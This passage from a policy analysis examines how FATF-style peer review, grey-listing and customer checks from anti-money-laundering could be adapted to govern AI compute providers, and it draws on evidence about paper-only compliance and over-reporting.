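The few large compute providers could organise a shared checking service more easily than thousands of banks could. It would also help them detect a customer who rents from several providers. But if each provider remained liable for mistakes, each would probably repeat the checks and save little. Errors would also spread, because a nominee owner who deceived the service would gain access to every provider. An honest company with a wrong entry would lose access everywhere and need a quick way to appeal.

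Governments can pay a provider to serve places where no private provider will stay. The World Bank is financing an emergency service for Pacific countries that are about to lose their last correspondent bank in a major currency. Finding a replacement normally takes six to nine months. During that time, a bank contracted under the project would carry payments for local banks that met its compliance standards. The project took effect in April 2025 and has $68 million for this and related reforms. By the end of that year, the project team had shortlisted three proposals and hoped to sign a contract by June 2026, according to the Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

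A regional organisation could do something similar for computing by renting a few hundred chips and dividing them among universities and companies in its member states. The provider would have one well-known customer instead of 30 obscure ones. But the organisation would be a reseller and would have to check the final users itself, in countries where company records may be poor. The provider could reasonably ask to audit the organisation's files, and could limit each user to so few chips that creating a false identity to get them wouldn't be worthwhile.

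## Peer review and the listing of states

A compute provider that lacks the resources to study a small country's company law could rely on someone else's study. Banks can already consult the FATF's mutual evaluations, and some proposals for governing AI would copy that system of peer review and listing.

### From selection to the debate in plenary

The FATF is in its fifth round of evaluations, which uses a methodology adopted in 2022. This round should take six years, while earlier ones took ten on average, according to the FATF (2022). The FATF's procedures (FATF, 2024), which it amended again in June 2026, set out each step.

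FATF members decide the order of evaluations at their plenary meetings, held three times a year. The time since a country's last evaluation counts most, followed by its risks and the size of its economy and financial sector. They can normally consider two or three reports at each meeting, or 36 to 54 in six years. The FATF has about 40 members, so the schedule has little slack.

A team of five or six experts from other states carries out the evaluation. It includes at least one lawyer, one specialist in financial supervision and one in law enforcement. Every member must supply experts, and a member that has not done its share by June 2031 will have to pay a charge. Three reviewers, from countries other than the assessors' own, comment on the team's work.

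Seven months before the site visit, the country completes a questionnaire about its laws and institutions. For technical compliance, the assessors re-examine only the recommendations where the country has changed its rules or the FATF has changed the standard. The FATF also asks other members how well the country has helped with their investigations, and the country can respond to their answers. The assessors then write a note on which risks deserve more or less attention. They try to agree on it with the country but have the final say.

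The visit usually lasts about two weeks. The team meets ministries, supervisors, police and the financial intelligence unit, as well as banks and other regulated businesses. It rates technical compliance with each of the 40 recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. It also rates effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low for each of 11 outcomes, such as good supervision.

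The plenary debates each report for three or four hours, mostly focusing on effectiveness. It can change the assessors' text only by consensus, so a country can't get a better rating with the support of just a few members. After a final check for quality and consistency, the FATF publishes the report.

### Follow-up, listing and removal

Each report comes with a list of "key recommended actions", which the country should complete within three years. How closely other states check its progress depends on its ratings.

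| Procedure | Condition of the country's system | Who judges progress on results | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular follow-up | Substantially or highly effective | The country itself | After about three years |
| Enhanced follow-up | Needs major improvements | Experts from other states | After about three years |
| Active review for possible listing | Needs fundamental improvements | A group of experts from the FATF and the region | After one year |

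A country enters active review if its ratings fall below set thresholds and the FATF considers it a priority. It then has a year of observation to correct the worst problems. If too many remain, the FATF draws up an action plan with deadlines, asks the government for a "high-level political commitment" to it, and puts the country on the grey list. Kuwait's plan, from February 2026, had three items, while Bosnia and Herzegovina's, from June, had nine, including effective penalties for banks and accurate information on who owns companies.

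When a country has substantially completed its plan, the FATF sends a team to check that the reforms have begun and that the government still supports them. If the visit goes well, the next plenary can remove the country from the list. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco reached this stage in June 2026 and left the list on 30 October. They had been listed for between two years (Côte d'Ivoire) and four years (the Congo).

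The FATF added no countries in October, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta. That left 18 on the grey list. Vietnam has until the next plenary to make "tangible improvements" before the FATF considers further steps. The most severe would be to move it from the grey list to the harsher list, as the FATF did with Myanmar in 2022.

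The FATF asks states to end all correspondent banking relationships with banks from North Korea, which is also on the harsher list. Iran has left most of its action plan undone since 2016. Both countries were already under heavy sanctions, so the FATF had little left to threaten them with.

### Regional bodies and the new priorities

Nine regional bodies evaluate most of the countries outside the FATF, and together with the FATF they cover more than 200 jurisdictions. The FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* says they should use the same or similar procedures, but they keep their own timetables. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering will start follow-up for the current round only in 2030, according to its *Global 5th Round ME Policy & Procedures*. A country that belongs to both the FATF and a regional body has a joint evaluation, in which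 the FATF's view normally prevails. The FATF also controls the lists, whichever body did the evaluation.

In October 2024 the FATF (2024) changed which countries it reviews first for possible listing. Among those with poor enough ratings, it now gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries whose financial sector holds over $10 billion. Countries that the United Nations classes as least developed are exempt unless the FATF finds that they pose a significant risk. Even then they may get two years of observation instead of one. The FATF expects the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round.

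### What listing costs a country

Being on the grey list carries no formal restrictions, but banks and investors may treat the country as riskier. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, estimated the damage from quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Their basic equation is:

capital inflow = effect × listing + influence of other factors + country's usual level + error

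The variable "listing" equals 1 around the time a country joins the list and 0 otherwise. Dozens of other factors, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, also affect capital flows, so Kida and Paetzold used the lasso, a statistical method that starts with many possible factors and drops those that add little to the prediction. They found that listing reduced inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Their separate estimates for direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows add up to 9.5 percent, so none of these figures is very exact.

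The Inter-American Development Bank published a much lower estimate in April 2026. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, wanted to isolate the effect of the formal listing from everything investors already knew about the country. Their first method uses machine learning to predict both the capital flows and the listing from economic conditions, and then compares what the predictions miss:

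flow − predicted flow = effect × (listing − predicted listing) + error

If inflows fall below the prediction when a country joins the list unexpectedly, the listing is probably responsible. The estimated fall in inflows was 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. The second method compares flows just before and just after the FATF publishes its decision. The estimated drop was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which is reliable only if nothing else affected the listed countries at the same time.

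Kida and Paetzold also divided flows by quarterly GDP, so the two studies use the same unit. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, Kida and Paetzold's estimate means a loss of $1.9 billion a quarter, while Lagarda and Verastegui's means a loss of between $325 million and $650 million a quarter.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counts. Investors may leave before the evaluation ends, and Kida and Paetzold's estimate can include some of that early reaction, whereas Lagarda and Verastegui tried to remove it. The choice of countries also matters, because Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, which make up nearly all of Kida and Paetzold's sample. The studies also control for different factors.

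The lower figure is the better estimate of what a list achieves by itself. Earlier research found anything from almost no effect to a fall of about 15 percent in bank inflows, so the effect seems real but its size is uncertain. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflow returns after a country leaves the list.

### Whether listed states reform

These losses give governments a reason to reform, but they do not show that any reform followed. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results do not show whether money laundering fell. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries made financing terrorism a crime sooner than others did, which is evidence of new laws. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a more critical 2025 study, in which Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of "superficial compliance".

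The list offers some support for that view. More than half of the 18 countries on it after October 2026 had also been on it in the 2010s and had completed an action plan to get off. They include Vietnam, Kenya, Nepal, Iraq and Kuwait. Some may have let their reforms lapse. But the FATF also raised its standards in the meantime, and began rating effectiveness only in its fourth round, so a country could return to the list without having become worse.

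Listing therefore seems able to get laws passed and agencies funded within a few years. There is much less evidence that the agencies then catch more criminals.

### Criticisms of the FATF

The FATF has about 40 members, who write standards that some 200 jurisdictions have to follow. It has tried to give non-members more of a voice. In June 2026 it launched a Global Strategy Group, in which the chairs of the regional bodies advise its president, and it lets some countries from regional bodies take part in its meetings as guests. These guests can influence decisions but can't vote. The small membership makes it easier to agree on detailed rules, which is one reason the FATF has achieved more than many larger organisations.

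Critics also accuse the FATF of being lenient with powerful members. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for rules on identifying who owns companies, but did not put the country on the grey list. The FATF raised the rating in 2024, after Congress had created an ownership register, and a year later the Treasury exempted American companies from that register. The FATF's procedures allow the plenary to reopen a country's case if the country weakens its rules, so its response to the American exemption is a fair test of whether it treats members equally.

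No G7 country has ever been on the FATF's grey list, although other FATF members have. Türkiye spent almost three years on it, and South Africa more than two and a half. Russia's membership has been suspended since 2023, but the FATF has not listed the country despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The FATF makes listing decisions by consensus, which protects any country with a few determined allies.

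The harm to poor countries is easier to document. In early 2025 more than half of the countries on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), a research and advisory organisation in Switzerland. By the end of October 2026, only 4 of the 18 listed countries were. The share fell because African countries completed their plans. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa all left the list in October 2025 (FATF, 2025), and three more followed in 2026. The new priorities can hardly explain the fall, since they apply only to the new round. Listing still harmed these countries while they were on the list, including through customers' loss of access to banks.

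Another objection is that the FATF puts pressure on parliaments without a treaty they have approved. In September 2020 Pakistan's government, which was trying to get off the grey list, used a joint sitting of parliament to pass bills that the Senate had rejected. Defenders can point out that the parliament did vote, and that countries also change their laws to satisfy lenders or trading partners. But a parliament facing a deadline and a loss of foreign capital has little freedom to refuse. The objection would be stronger in computing, where states have not agreed on what the checks are meant to prevent.

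### What a review of computing would examine

A similar review of compute providers could also rate laws and results separately.

| Subject | Question about the law | Test of results |
|---|---|---|
| Register of providers | Must large providers register? | Compare the register with chip sales and electricity use |
| Customer checks | Must providers identify beneficial owners? | Try to rent chips through a company with a hidden owner |
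| Reports | Must providers report suspicious or very large use? | Pick a sample of reports and ask what the authority did with each |
| Penalties | Can the state fine a provider or close it? | Compare actual penalties with the profit from a violation |
| Help for other states | Can the regulator share customer records? | Ask other states how quickly it answered their requests |

Test purchases would add a check that FATF evaluations lack. A provider can prepare its files for a visit, but it would not know which customer is an assessor. If a quarter of a country's providers would accept a customer with a false owner, approaching ten providers at random would expose at least one of them about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>). The assessors could place a large order and withdraw before signing, so the test would cost them little. The host government would have to agree in advance,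 because using false papers is normally a crime, and its officials would have to keep the test secret from the providers.

Assessors would also see how many chips each developer rents, and some assessors would come from countries with rival developers. The FATF requires its assessors to keep what they learn confidential, but a foreign government would usually be more interested in the size of a rival's next training run than in a bank's files. A review could reduce the risk of leaks by replacing customers' names with codes and letting only a neutral secretariat see the real names.

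The FATF's timetable, with evaluations six years apart, would be too slow. If computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, a country's capacity could grow 256-fold between evaluations. A yearly desk review comparing chip deliveries with registered providers could show which countries needed a visit sooner. The number of countries would be manageable, since reviewers working at the FATF's rate of six to nine reports a year would need about four or five years to cover the 32 countries that had specialised AI data centres in 2025.

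### Who could run it, and what would replace the loss of banking access

The FATF has experience reviewing and listing states, but its mandate covers illicit finance. Because it decides by consensus and China is a member, it could hardly adopt a standard meant to keep Chinese companies from renting chips. It might agree on a narrower standard that requires providers to know their customers and report very large use, whoever the customer is.

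The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would be a natural host because it houses the FATF's secretariat and has run peer reviews for decades, but Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states are not members. A group of states that control the supply of chips, such as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could start sooner and could withhold them, but it would be even smaller than the FATF. Giving the main host states a vote from the start would probably slow the group down, but they would have more reason to accept its findings.

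Access to chips is the obvious substitute for access to banks. Exporters could ship chips to a well-rated country without individual licences, but would check each delivery to a badly rated one. For a state with many data centres, this could matter more than the grey list. Malaysia's data centre and cloud investment averaged about RM41 billion a quarter in the first nine months of 2026, in an economy that produces roughly RM500 billion a quarter. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate would put the cost of grey-listing at between RM6.5 billion and RM13 billion. Not all of the investment depends on American chips, and companies will spend it over several years, but the difference is large enough that Malaysia would probably take such a threat seriously.

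The grey list also works because thousands of banks and investors adjust to it without being ordered to. But only a few companies and governments decide where advanced chips go, so a bad rating would have little effect on a military partner that the United States kept supplying. The threat would also have no effect on a country that has no data centres and wants none, though such a country has no computing to rent out.

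### Certifying whole countries

Egan and Heim saw a body like the FATF as a long-term goal and left its design open. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) sets out a fuller plan, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own AI industry, and the organisation would check whether each country met agreed standards. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

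Such an import ban would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified country's AI helped design a machine. Advanced chips are easier to trace, so it would be more practical to let only certified countries receive large numbers of them.

Certification would also require a country to act first, because it would have no certificate until it passed an evaluation, whereas it stays off the grey list until an evaluation goes badly. A state with few officials could wait years for a review, or fail it for lack of staff, and its universities would have to wait too. Requiring a certificate only for large clusters would spare most of these countries, and technical assistance could help the others prepare.

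Civil aviation already combines an international standard with enforcement by a single state. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets safety standards and audits governments. The US aviation regulator assesses for itself whether a foreign government meets them, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States. The regulator downgraded Malaysia in November 2019 and restored its rating in October 2022. Malaysia had accepted the standards as a member of the organisation, so it could dispute only the American judgement that it had failed to meet them.

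### One state's list

The American list of five countries with a higher risk of diversion, which include Malaysia and Singapore, is not based on an agreed standard. The United States could act as soon as it saw a problem, whereas Kuwait joined the grey list 20 months after its evaluation report. A single government can also use secret intelligence that it would never show to a plenary of 40 members.

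A state that draws up its own list can favour its friends and its own companies, and it does not have to let a listed country reply or tell it how to get off the list. Listed countries have no part in the decision, so they have less reason to accept it. The American threat against states that tolerate evasion has the same weakness, because the United States alone decides what counts as tolerating it. A multilateral review is probably better for judging how a country's institutions work, while a national list is probably better for stopping a particular shipment.

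None of the five countries was on the FATF's grey list at the end of October, and four of them (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore) are FATF members. The two lists measure different things. Diversion requires a busy port, many data centres and a plausible reason to buy thousands of chips, all of which a well-run trading country has.

### Malaysia and Singapore

In its new round of reviews, the FATF adopted Malaysia's report in October 2025 and Singapore's, prepared jointly with the Asia/Pacific Group, in February 2026 (FATF 2026). The two countries' absence from the grey list proves little so far, because even a country with very poor ratings first gets a year of observation, which for Singapore would run until February 2027.

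FATF evaluations cover several things that would matter for computing, including whether the authorities can find out who owns a company, whether they help foreign investigators and whether prosecutors bring difficult cases. Good ratings on these points would suggest that a country could trace the parent of a customer like Megaspeed's and take a dishonest reseller to court. Singapore showed this kind of ability when it brought fraud charges over servers sent to Malaysia.

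The FATF also rates how well countries prevent the financing of weapons proliferation, but its procedures limit this risk "strictly and only" to breaches of certain financial sanctions, which stem from UN resolutions on North Korea and Iran. The rating is therefore not relevant here, although BIS justifies its chip controls partly by the danger of such weapons. If a Malaysian provider rented 5,000 chips to a company in Shenzhen, Malaysia's rating would not change, even if the United States considered the deal a threat to its security.

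The evaluation also leaves out the records that matter most. Even with an excellent financial intelligence unit, Malaysia's trade minister would still have to ask Washington who imports Nvidia's chips. Singapore's company register lists Megaspeed's subsidiaries, but not who used the company's computers or where the missing chips went. By the tests in the table, Singapore would probably do well on investigations, while Malaysia would do badly on its register of providers until it passed the disclosure law its minister has proposed.

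A chip exporter could reasonably use a country's good financial record to decide how far to trust that country's ownership data and courts. The exporter would still need separate evidence that someone there counts the chips and knows who rents them.

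## Compliance that exists only on paper

An assessor can read a country's law on customer checks in an afternoon but may need months to find out whether anyone obeys it. Governments and companies know this, so they have a reason to concentrate on what the assessor will see. The result is compliance theatre, meaning procedures that satisfy an assessor but do little to stop the conduct they target. Banking has decades of experience with it, but compute providers have had few customer-check laws to obey, so much of what follows about them is inferred from banking.

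### Why paperwork is the easier choice

A government that wants to stay off the FATF's grey list needs both laws and results, and the laws are easier to produce. Officials can copy most of the text from a model law or a neighbouring country, and parliament can pass it within months. Enforcement means paying staff every year, annoys businesses that the government wants to attract, and may expose people with friends in the cabinet. If the crime that produced the money happened abroad, most of the benefit of enforcement goes to another country.

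Some officials come to treat a good evaluation as the policy's goal. When Ferwerda (2018) asked policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors across the European Union about the goal of anti-money-laundering policy, their answers included reducing money laundering, fighting drug crime, confiscating criminals' assets and complying with the FATF's 40 recommendations. For officials whose goal is to comply with the recommendations, passing the law is already substantial progress.

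A company has a similar reason to collect a document without checking it. Suppose a provider could spend $2,000 to trace the owners of a customer who wants 1,000 chips. In the earlier example of a fine, such a customer brought in a profit of about $5.3 million a year. The search costs little by comparison, but the provider loses that profit if it finds an owner it must refuse. If inspectors check only that the file contains an ownership form, the provider makes more money by collecting the form and not reading it.

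*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) quotes Marcus Pleyer, then president of the FATF, who said in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took "a basic tick-box approach". Companies and governments also help each other to comply only on paper. A regulator with no skilled inspectors can accept a company's complete files as proof of good checks, and the government can then show assessors how many complete files its companies have.

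### The gap between laws and results

Drawing on 120 mutual evaluations, the FATF (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but far fewer had good results. The table counts a country as effective if it received either of the top two of the four effectiveness ratings.

| Area | Countries with satisfactory laws | Effective countries |
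|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and other precautions by firms | 81% (customer checks by financial institutions) | 3% |
| Supervision | 88% (supervisors' powers) | 10% |
| Information on who owns companies | 52% | 9% |
| Cooperation with other states | Over 80% | About 50% |

Supervisors in nearly every country had the power to act, but a closer reading of 59 reports found that their sanctions had little or no effect in 59 percent of cases. Firms' precautions were weak in rich countries too. No FATF member scored above "moderate" for them, though a few non-members did. Countries did much better at cooperating with each other, perhaps because a foreign investigator who gets no answer will complain.

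The first results of the new round look similar. ACAMS's *FATF gives Belgium mixed review* (2025) reports that Belgium was compliant or largely compliant with 33 of the 40 recommendations but only moderately effective in 9 of 11 areas. FATF's *Austria's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) rates Austria moderately effective in 8 of the 11 areas, although it gives the country the top rating for information on company ownership.

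The gap depends partly on the FATF counting "moderate" ratings as ineffective. *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* also argues that the FATF's rating method labels outputs and activities as outcomes. If so, a country could improve its rating by training more inspectors and opening more cases, without any fall in crime.

### Asking for an anonymous company

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman measured behaviour directly by having their team send 7,146 email requests in 2010 and 2011 to nearly 3,800 firms that set up companies for clients, in more than 170 countries and territories. The team posed as consultants who wanted to limit their taxes and legal liability and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm required.

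International standards require that companies be traceable to their real owners. The researchers therefore counted a firm as compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document, partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it asked for no photo identification.

About 61 percent of the emails received no answer. Of the 2,781 replies, 616, or 22 percent, offered a company without identification. Findley and colleagues turn such results into a measure of how long a dishonest customer would have to search:

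average number of approaches needed = 1 ÷ share of approaches that produce an anonymous offer

A customer would have had to make more than 25 approaches in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD's mostly rich member states. American firms seldom replied to foreigners, but 274 of the 660 that did, or 42 percent, did not ask for identification.

This result is evidence against judging a country by its reputation, but compliance that exists only on paper doesn't explain all of it. Many countries did not regulate these firms, so some firms broke an international standard without breaking domestic law. The FATF's later review of rules for lawyers, accountants and similar professions found the same weakness. Seven members that account for more than half of the world's GDP scored below 50 percent, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF publishes horizontal review of gatekeepers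 technical compliance related to corruption*. Tax havens, by contrast, had adopted strict laws under foreign pressure. Being blacklisted would have hurt them more because their economies depend on selling companies to foreigners.

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared firms' answers with the FATF's ratings of their countries. Ratings for two relevant recommendations predicted almost nothing. Ratings for a third, on information about company owners, explained less than 4 percent of the variation in firms' behaviour. When Findley and colleagues used a broader index of financial laws and left out places with fewer than ten replies, the index explained 17 percent of the variation. Laws seem to matter, but someone who knew only a country's laws would often misjudge its firms.

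Allred and colleagues also tested whether reminding firms of the rules by email improved their behavior. Some emails mentioned the FATF standard, some added that violations could lead to penalties, and others appealed to the reader's wish to do the right thing. None of these significantly raised compliance across the whole sample. In tax havens, mentioning penalties cut the share of emails that led to a request for certified identification from 40 to 24 percent, while the share without a reply rose from 35 to 45 percent. Some firms may have dropped a suspicious customer without saying so. Offering to pay a premium had a clearer effect, making firms less likely to comply, according to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014).

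The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021. The share of approaches that produced an anonymous offer rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share that led to a request for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two samples contain different firms, so compliance may not have declined, but there is no sign that it improved after a decade of new ownership laws. Several countries opened public ownership registers during that decade without checking what companies entered, and the British register listed an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

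The experiment has limits. The researchers found the firms mainly through internet searches. Firms that did not answer may have been screening out a dubious customer or just ignoring foreigners. Most were probably ignoring foreigners, since fewer than 5 percent of them replied to a later, harmless enquiry. The researchers also stopped before buying a company, though Sharman had earlier gone through to the last step with 45 firms and none changed its requirements. For a study of compliance on paper, the most important limit is that a firm passed by asking for a document, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have read it.

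In a follow-up study, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed shell companies and asked internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Under international rules, banks are expected to treat these customers differently, but the 2022 paper reports that banks, like the firms that sell companies, showed "remarkably little sensitivity to customer risk". A bank that asks every customer the same questions and ignores the answers will have complete files without having really checked anyone.

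### How much criminal money the authorities seize

The best-known verdict on the whole system is a single percentage:

interception rate = criminal money seized ÷ criminal money earned

Ronald Pol, a researcher who has written several critiques of the anti-money-laundering system, estimates that the authorities seize about $3 billion of $3 trillion a year, or 0.1 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes him putting the cost to banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion, a hundred times the amount seized. Writing for the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz, Pol cites a United Nations estimate of 0.2 percent worldwide and a Europol estimate of 1.1 percent in Europe. ACC Docket's *“Almost Completely Ineffective” Money Laundering Regulations* gives his own range for individual countries as 0.1 to 3.3 percent.

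The amount seized is fairly well known, but the amount earned is a guess. In 2001 the FBI estimated that between $600 billion and $1.5 trillion was laundered worldwide each year. If the authorities seized $3 billion of that, they seized between 0.2 and 0.5 percent. The definitions and dates differ, but the rate is tiny either way.

A low interception rate does not necessarily mean that customer checks have failed. If the checks deter crime, criminals earn less, but seizures do not include the money they never earned. Suppose the checks reduced criminal earnings from $4 trillion to $3 trillion while seizures stayed at $3 billion. The interception rate would rise only from 0.075 to 0.1 percent, even though the checks had prevented $1 trillion in criminal earnings.

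*Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025) reports that Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the evidence and found none that the laws had deterred laundering. One reason they give is that the United States and other rich countries did not adopt critical parts of the system themselves. But poor data make any effect hard to detect. *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (Levi, 2020) argues that the system's goals have never been clear, and that what happens to firms' reports is far less transparent than the pressure to file them. The system is expensive and nobody has shown that it reduces crime, but the evidence does not rule out that it prevents some.

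A scheme for compute providers could avoid part of this problem, because chip manufacturers know how many chips they have sold, whereas nobody knows how much money criminals earn. A regulator could calculate what share of those chips it can locate and match to a customer, provided it starts collecting the figures when the duty begins.

### When more reports mean less information

A government that suspects firms of ignoring their duties may raise the fine for failing to report a suspicious customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how this can backfire even if every firm is honest.

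In his model, a bank watches a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. It can report the transaction or not, but it cannot convey in a short report everything that its staff know. The government decides what to investigate on the basis of the reports. It fines the bank if it proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one. The bank therefore reports when:

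probability of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report

A higher fine makes it worthwhile for a bank to report less suspicious cases. The government cannot tell these from the serious ones, so each new report makes the others less useful. If the bank reports every case, the government learns no more than it would from no reports at all.

The effect is easy to see in an example, which uses invented numbers. A bank has 2,000 customers, of whom 10 are illicit, and the authorities can investigate 50 a year. If the bank reports only clearly suspicious customers, it flags 80 percent of the illicit ones and 5 percent of the rest. The expected number of reports is:

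0.80 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,990 = 107.5

Eight of these concern illicit customers. If the authorities choose 50 reports at random, they find 8 × 50 ÷ 107.5 = 3.7 cases on average.

Suppose the bank then lowers its standard and flags 95 percent of the illicit customers and 30 percent of the rest. It now sends 606.5 reports, of which 9.5 concern illicit customers. With 50 investigations, the authorities find 9.5 × 50 ÷ 606.5 = 0.8 cases, far fewer than before, even though the bank misses fewer criminals. They would need about 238 investigations to match the earlier number.

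The fine determines which standard the bank chooses. The table assumes that a report costs $100 and that the authorities have a 20 percent chance of discovering an illicit customer the bank did not report.

| Fine for a missed case | Customers the bank reports | Reports | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $7,000 | None | 0 | 0.25 |
| $7,000 to $166,000 | Clearly suspicious ones | 107.5 | 3.7 |
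| $166,000 to $1.4 million | Slightly unusual ones too | 606.5 | 0.8 |
| Above $1.4 million | All | 2,000 | 0.25 |

If the bank files no reports, the authorities pick 50 of its 2,000 customers at random and find 0.25 cases on average. They do no better if the bank reports everyone.

Takáts considers American experience consistent with his model. Fines and reports both rose in the decade before his paper, especially after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, while prosecutions for money laundering fell and estimates of its volume stayed stable. Regulators complained of "defensive filing". But prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as a shift of investigators to terrorism, and evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared inspected banks, before and after their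 inspections, with banks that had not been inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Inspectors can object to useless reports as well as missing ones, whereas the fines in Takáts's model apply only to missing ones.

Takáts recommends lower fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they have a reason to leave out the weakest cases. The earlier calculation, which found that a small regulator needs very large fines, applies to providers that knowingly rent to forbidden customers. They are breaking the law for profit, and a large fine can deter them. When a provider has honestly misjudged a customer, the fine should be moderate, or the provider will protect itself by reporting everyone.

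The authorities can also ask for reports that require no judgement, such as a report on every customer who exceeds a compute threshold. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Forgotten History of Anti-Money Laundering Law* (2025) describes the FATF's early preference for reports based on suspicion as partly a historical accident, since it could have favoured reports on all international transactions or on particular places. A high compute threshold keeps the number of reports small. If only 40 customers in a country exceeded it, a regulator that could investigate 50 a year could look at them all. The crying-wolf problem would return if the government lowered the threshold until thousands of customers exceeded it.

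### What is documented in computing, and what is inference

The clearest example of a duty that can be met with paperwork alone is in the January 2026 US rule on selling H200 chips to China. The exporter certifies the buyer's customer checks in the licence application, and nobody independent has to confirm who will use the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does require an independent laboratory to test a sample of the chips before each shipment, but only to confirm their speed. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale.

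BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certification by any method it considers appropriate. It estimates that the rule will add 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate covers filling in the forms, not the checks behind them. Still, a form that takes 17 minutes is weak evidence that a data centre in Shanghai knows its customers. The rule does not show that any buyer has certified falsely.

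False statements about end use are better documented in chip sales than in rentals. Examples include the Earthmade Computer indictment and Singapore's fraud case, though these are accusations and concern the delivery of machines. It is reasonable to infer that customers would lie as readily about how they use rented chips, since renting a chip involves no shipment that customs officers could find.

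Copied ownership forms are a plausible problem, though no case has been documented in computing. A provider may accept the form that a customer prepared for its bank, and the bank may have relied on a company register that accepted the customer's own statement. All three organisations then hold the same information and can cite each other as confirmation, so the provider's file looks well supported even though nobody has checked the information.

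A provider may ask a reseller to declare that it knows its customers, and the reseller may ask the same of a smaller reseller. If each of three companies in such a chain had an independent 20 percent chance of passing on a false declaration unnoticed, about 49 percent of such chains would contain at least one failure (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>). Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of Megaspeed's creation, which suggests how little time a company may spend on such a check but does not prove that the check was only a formality.

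Firm evidence shows that licence conditions can go uninspected. BIS's auditors found that officers had never carried out some approved checks, though these checks concerned exports in general, not data centres specifically.

Operators could install monitoring software and still comply only on paper. *Beyond Training* assessed 20 ways to monitor and control the use of finished AI models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable, state-backed, uncooperative operator. Such an operator could truthfully say it had installed the required tools, and an assessor who checked only for their presence would rate it fully compliant.

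### How to test for real compliance

Test purchases come closest to measuring what a provider does. Assessors can copy the bank experiment by sending pairs of orders that differ only in their risk. Suppose they send 20 providers one order from an ordinary company and one from a company with a hidden parent in Shenzhen. If 15 providers accept the first order and 14 accept the second, the checks make almost no difference, however many documents the providers requested. The assessors could also plant a mistake in the papers, such as a director who left the company two years ago according to the public register, and see whether the provider asks about it.

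Providers may learn to recognise testers. A new company that orders thousands of chips, has no website and asks detailed questions about paperwork would stand out, and providers might warn one another. Allred and colleagues wrote 33 versions of their email partly to avoid being recognised. Testers of compute providers would need companies with a believable history, which take time and money to create, and could not use the same ones for long.

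Refusals and closed accounts show whether a provider ever gives up revenue because of its checks. A provider that has never refused anyone has either very good customers or no real checks. But a provider can easily inflate its number of refusals. It could refuse 200 customers who each wanted four chips and keep the one who wanted 1,000. At the profits used earlier, the refusals would cost it $4 million a year, less than the $5.3 million it would earn from the large customer. It could also count incomplete applications as refusals, or reject everyone from one country and present that as caution. Assessors should therefore look at the size of the refused orders and the reason for each refusal.

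Another test is to pick 50 reports at random and ask the authority what it did with each one. If nobody opened most of them, the government's part of the reporting system exists only on paper, even if the providers did good work. An authority can game this test by opening a file on every report and closing it a week later. A provider can pad its record by reporting customers who have already left or whose names are in the newspapers. Checking the dates of reports can reveal this padding, because a useful report usually arrives before the scandal and while the customer is still renting.

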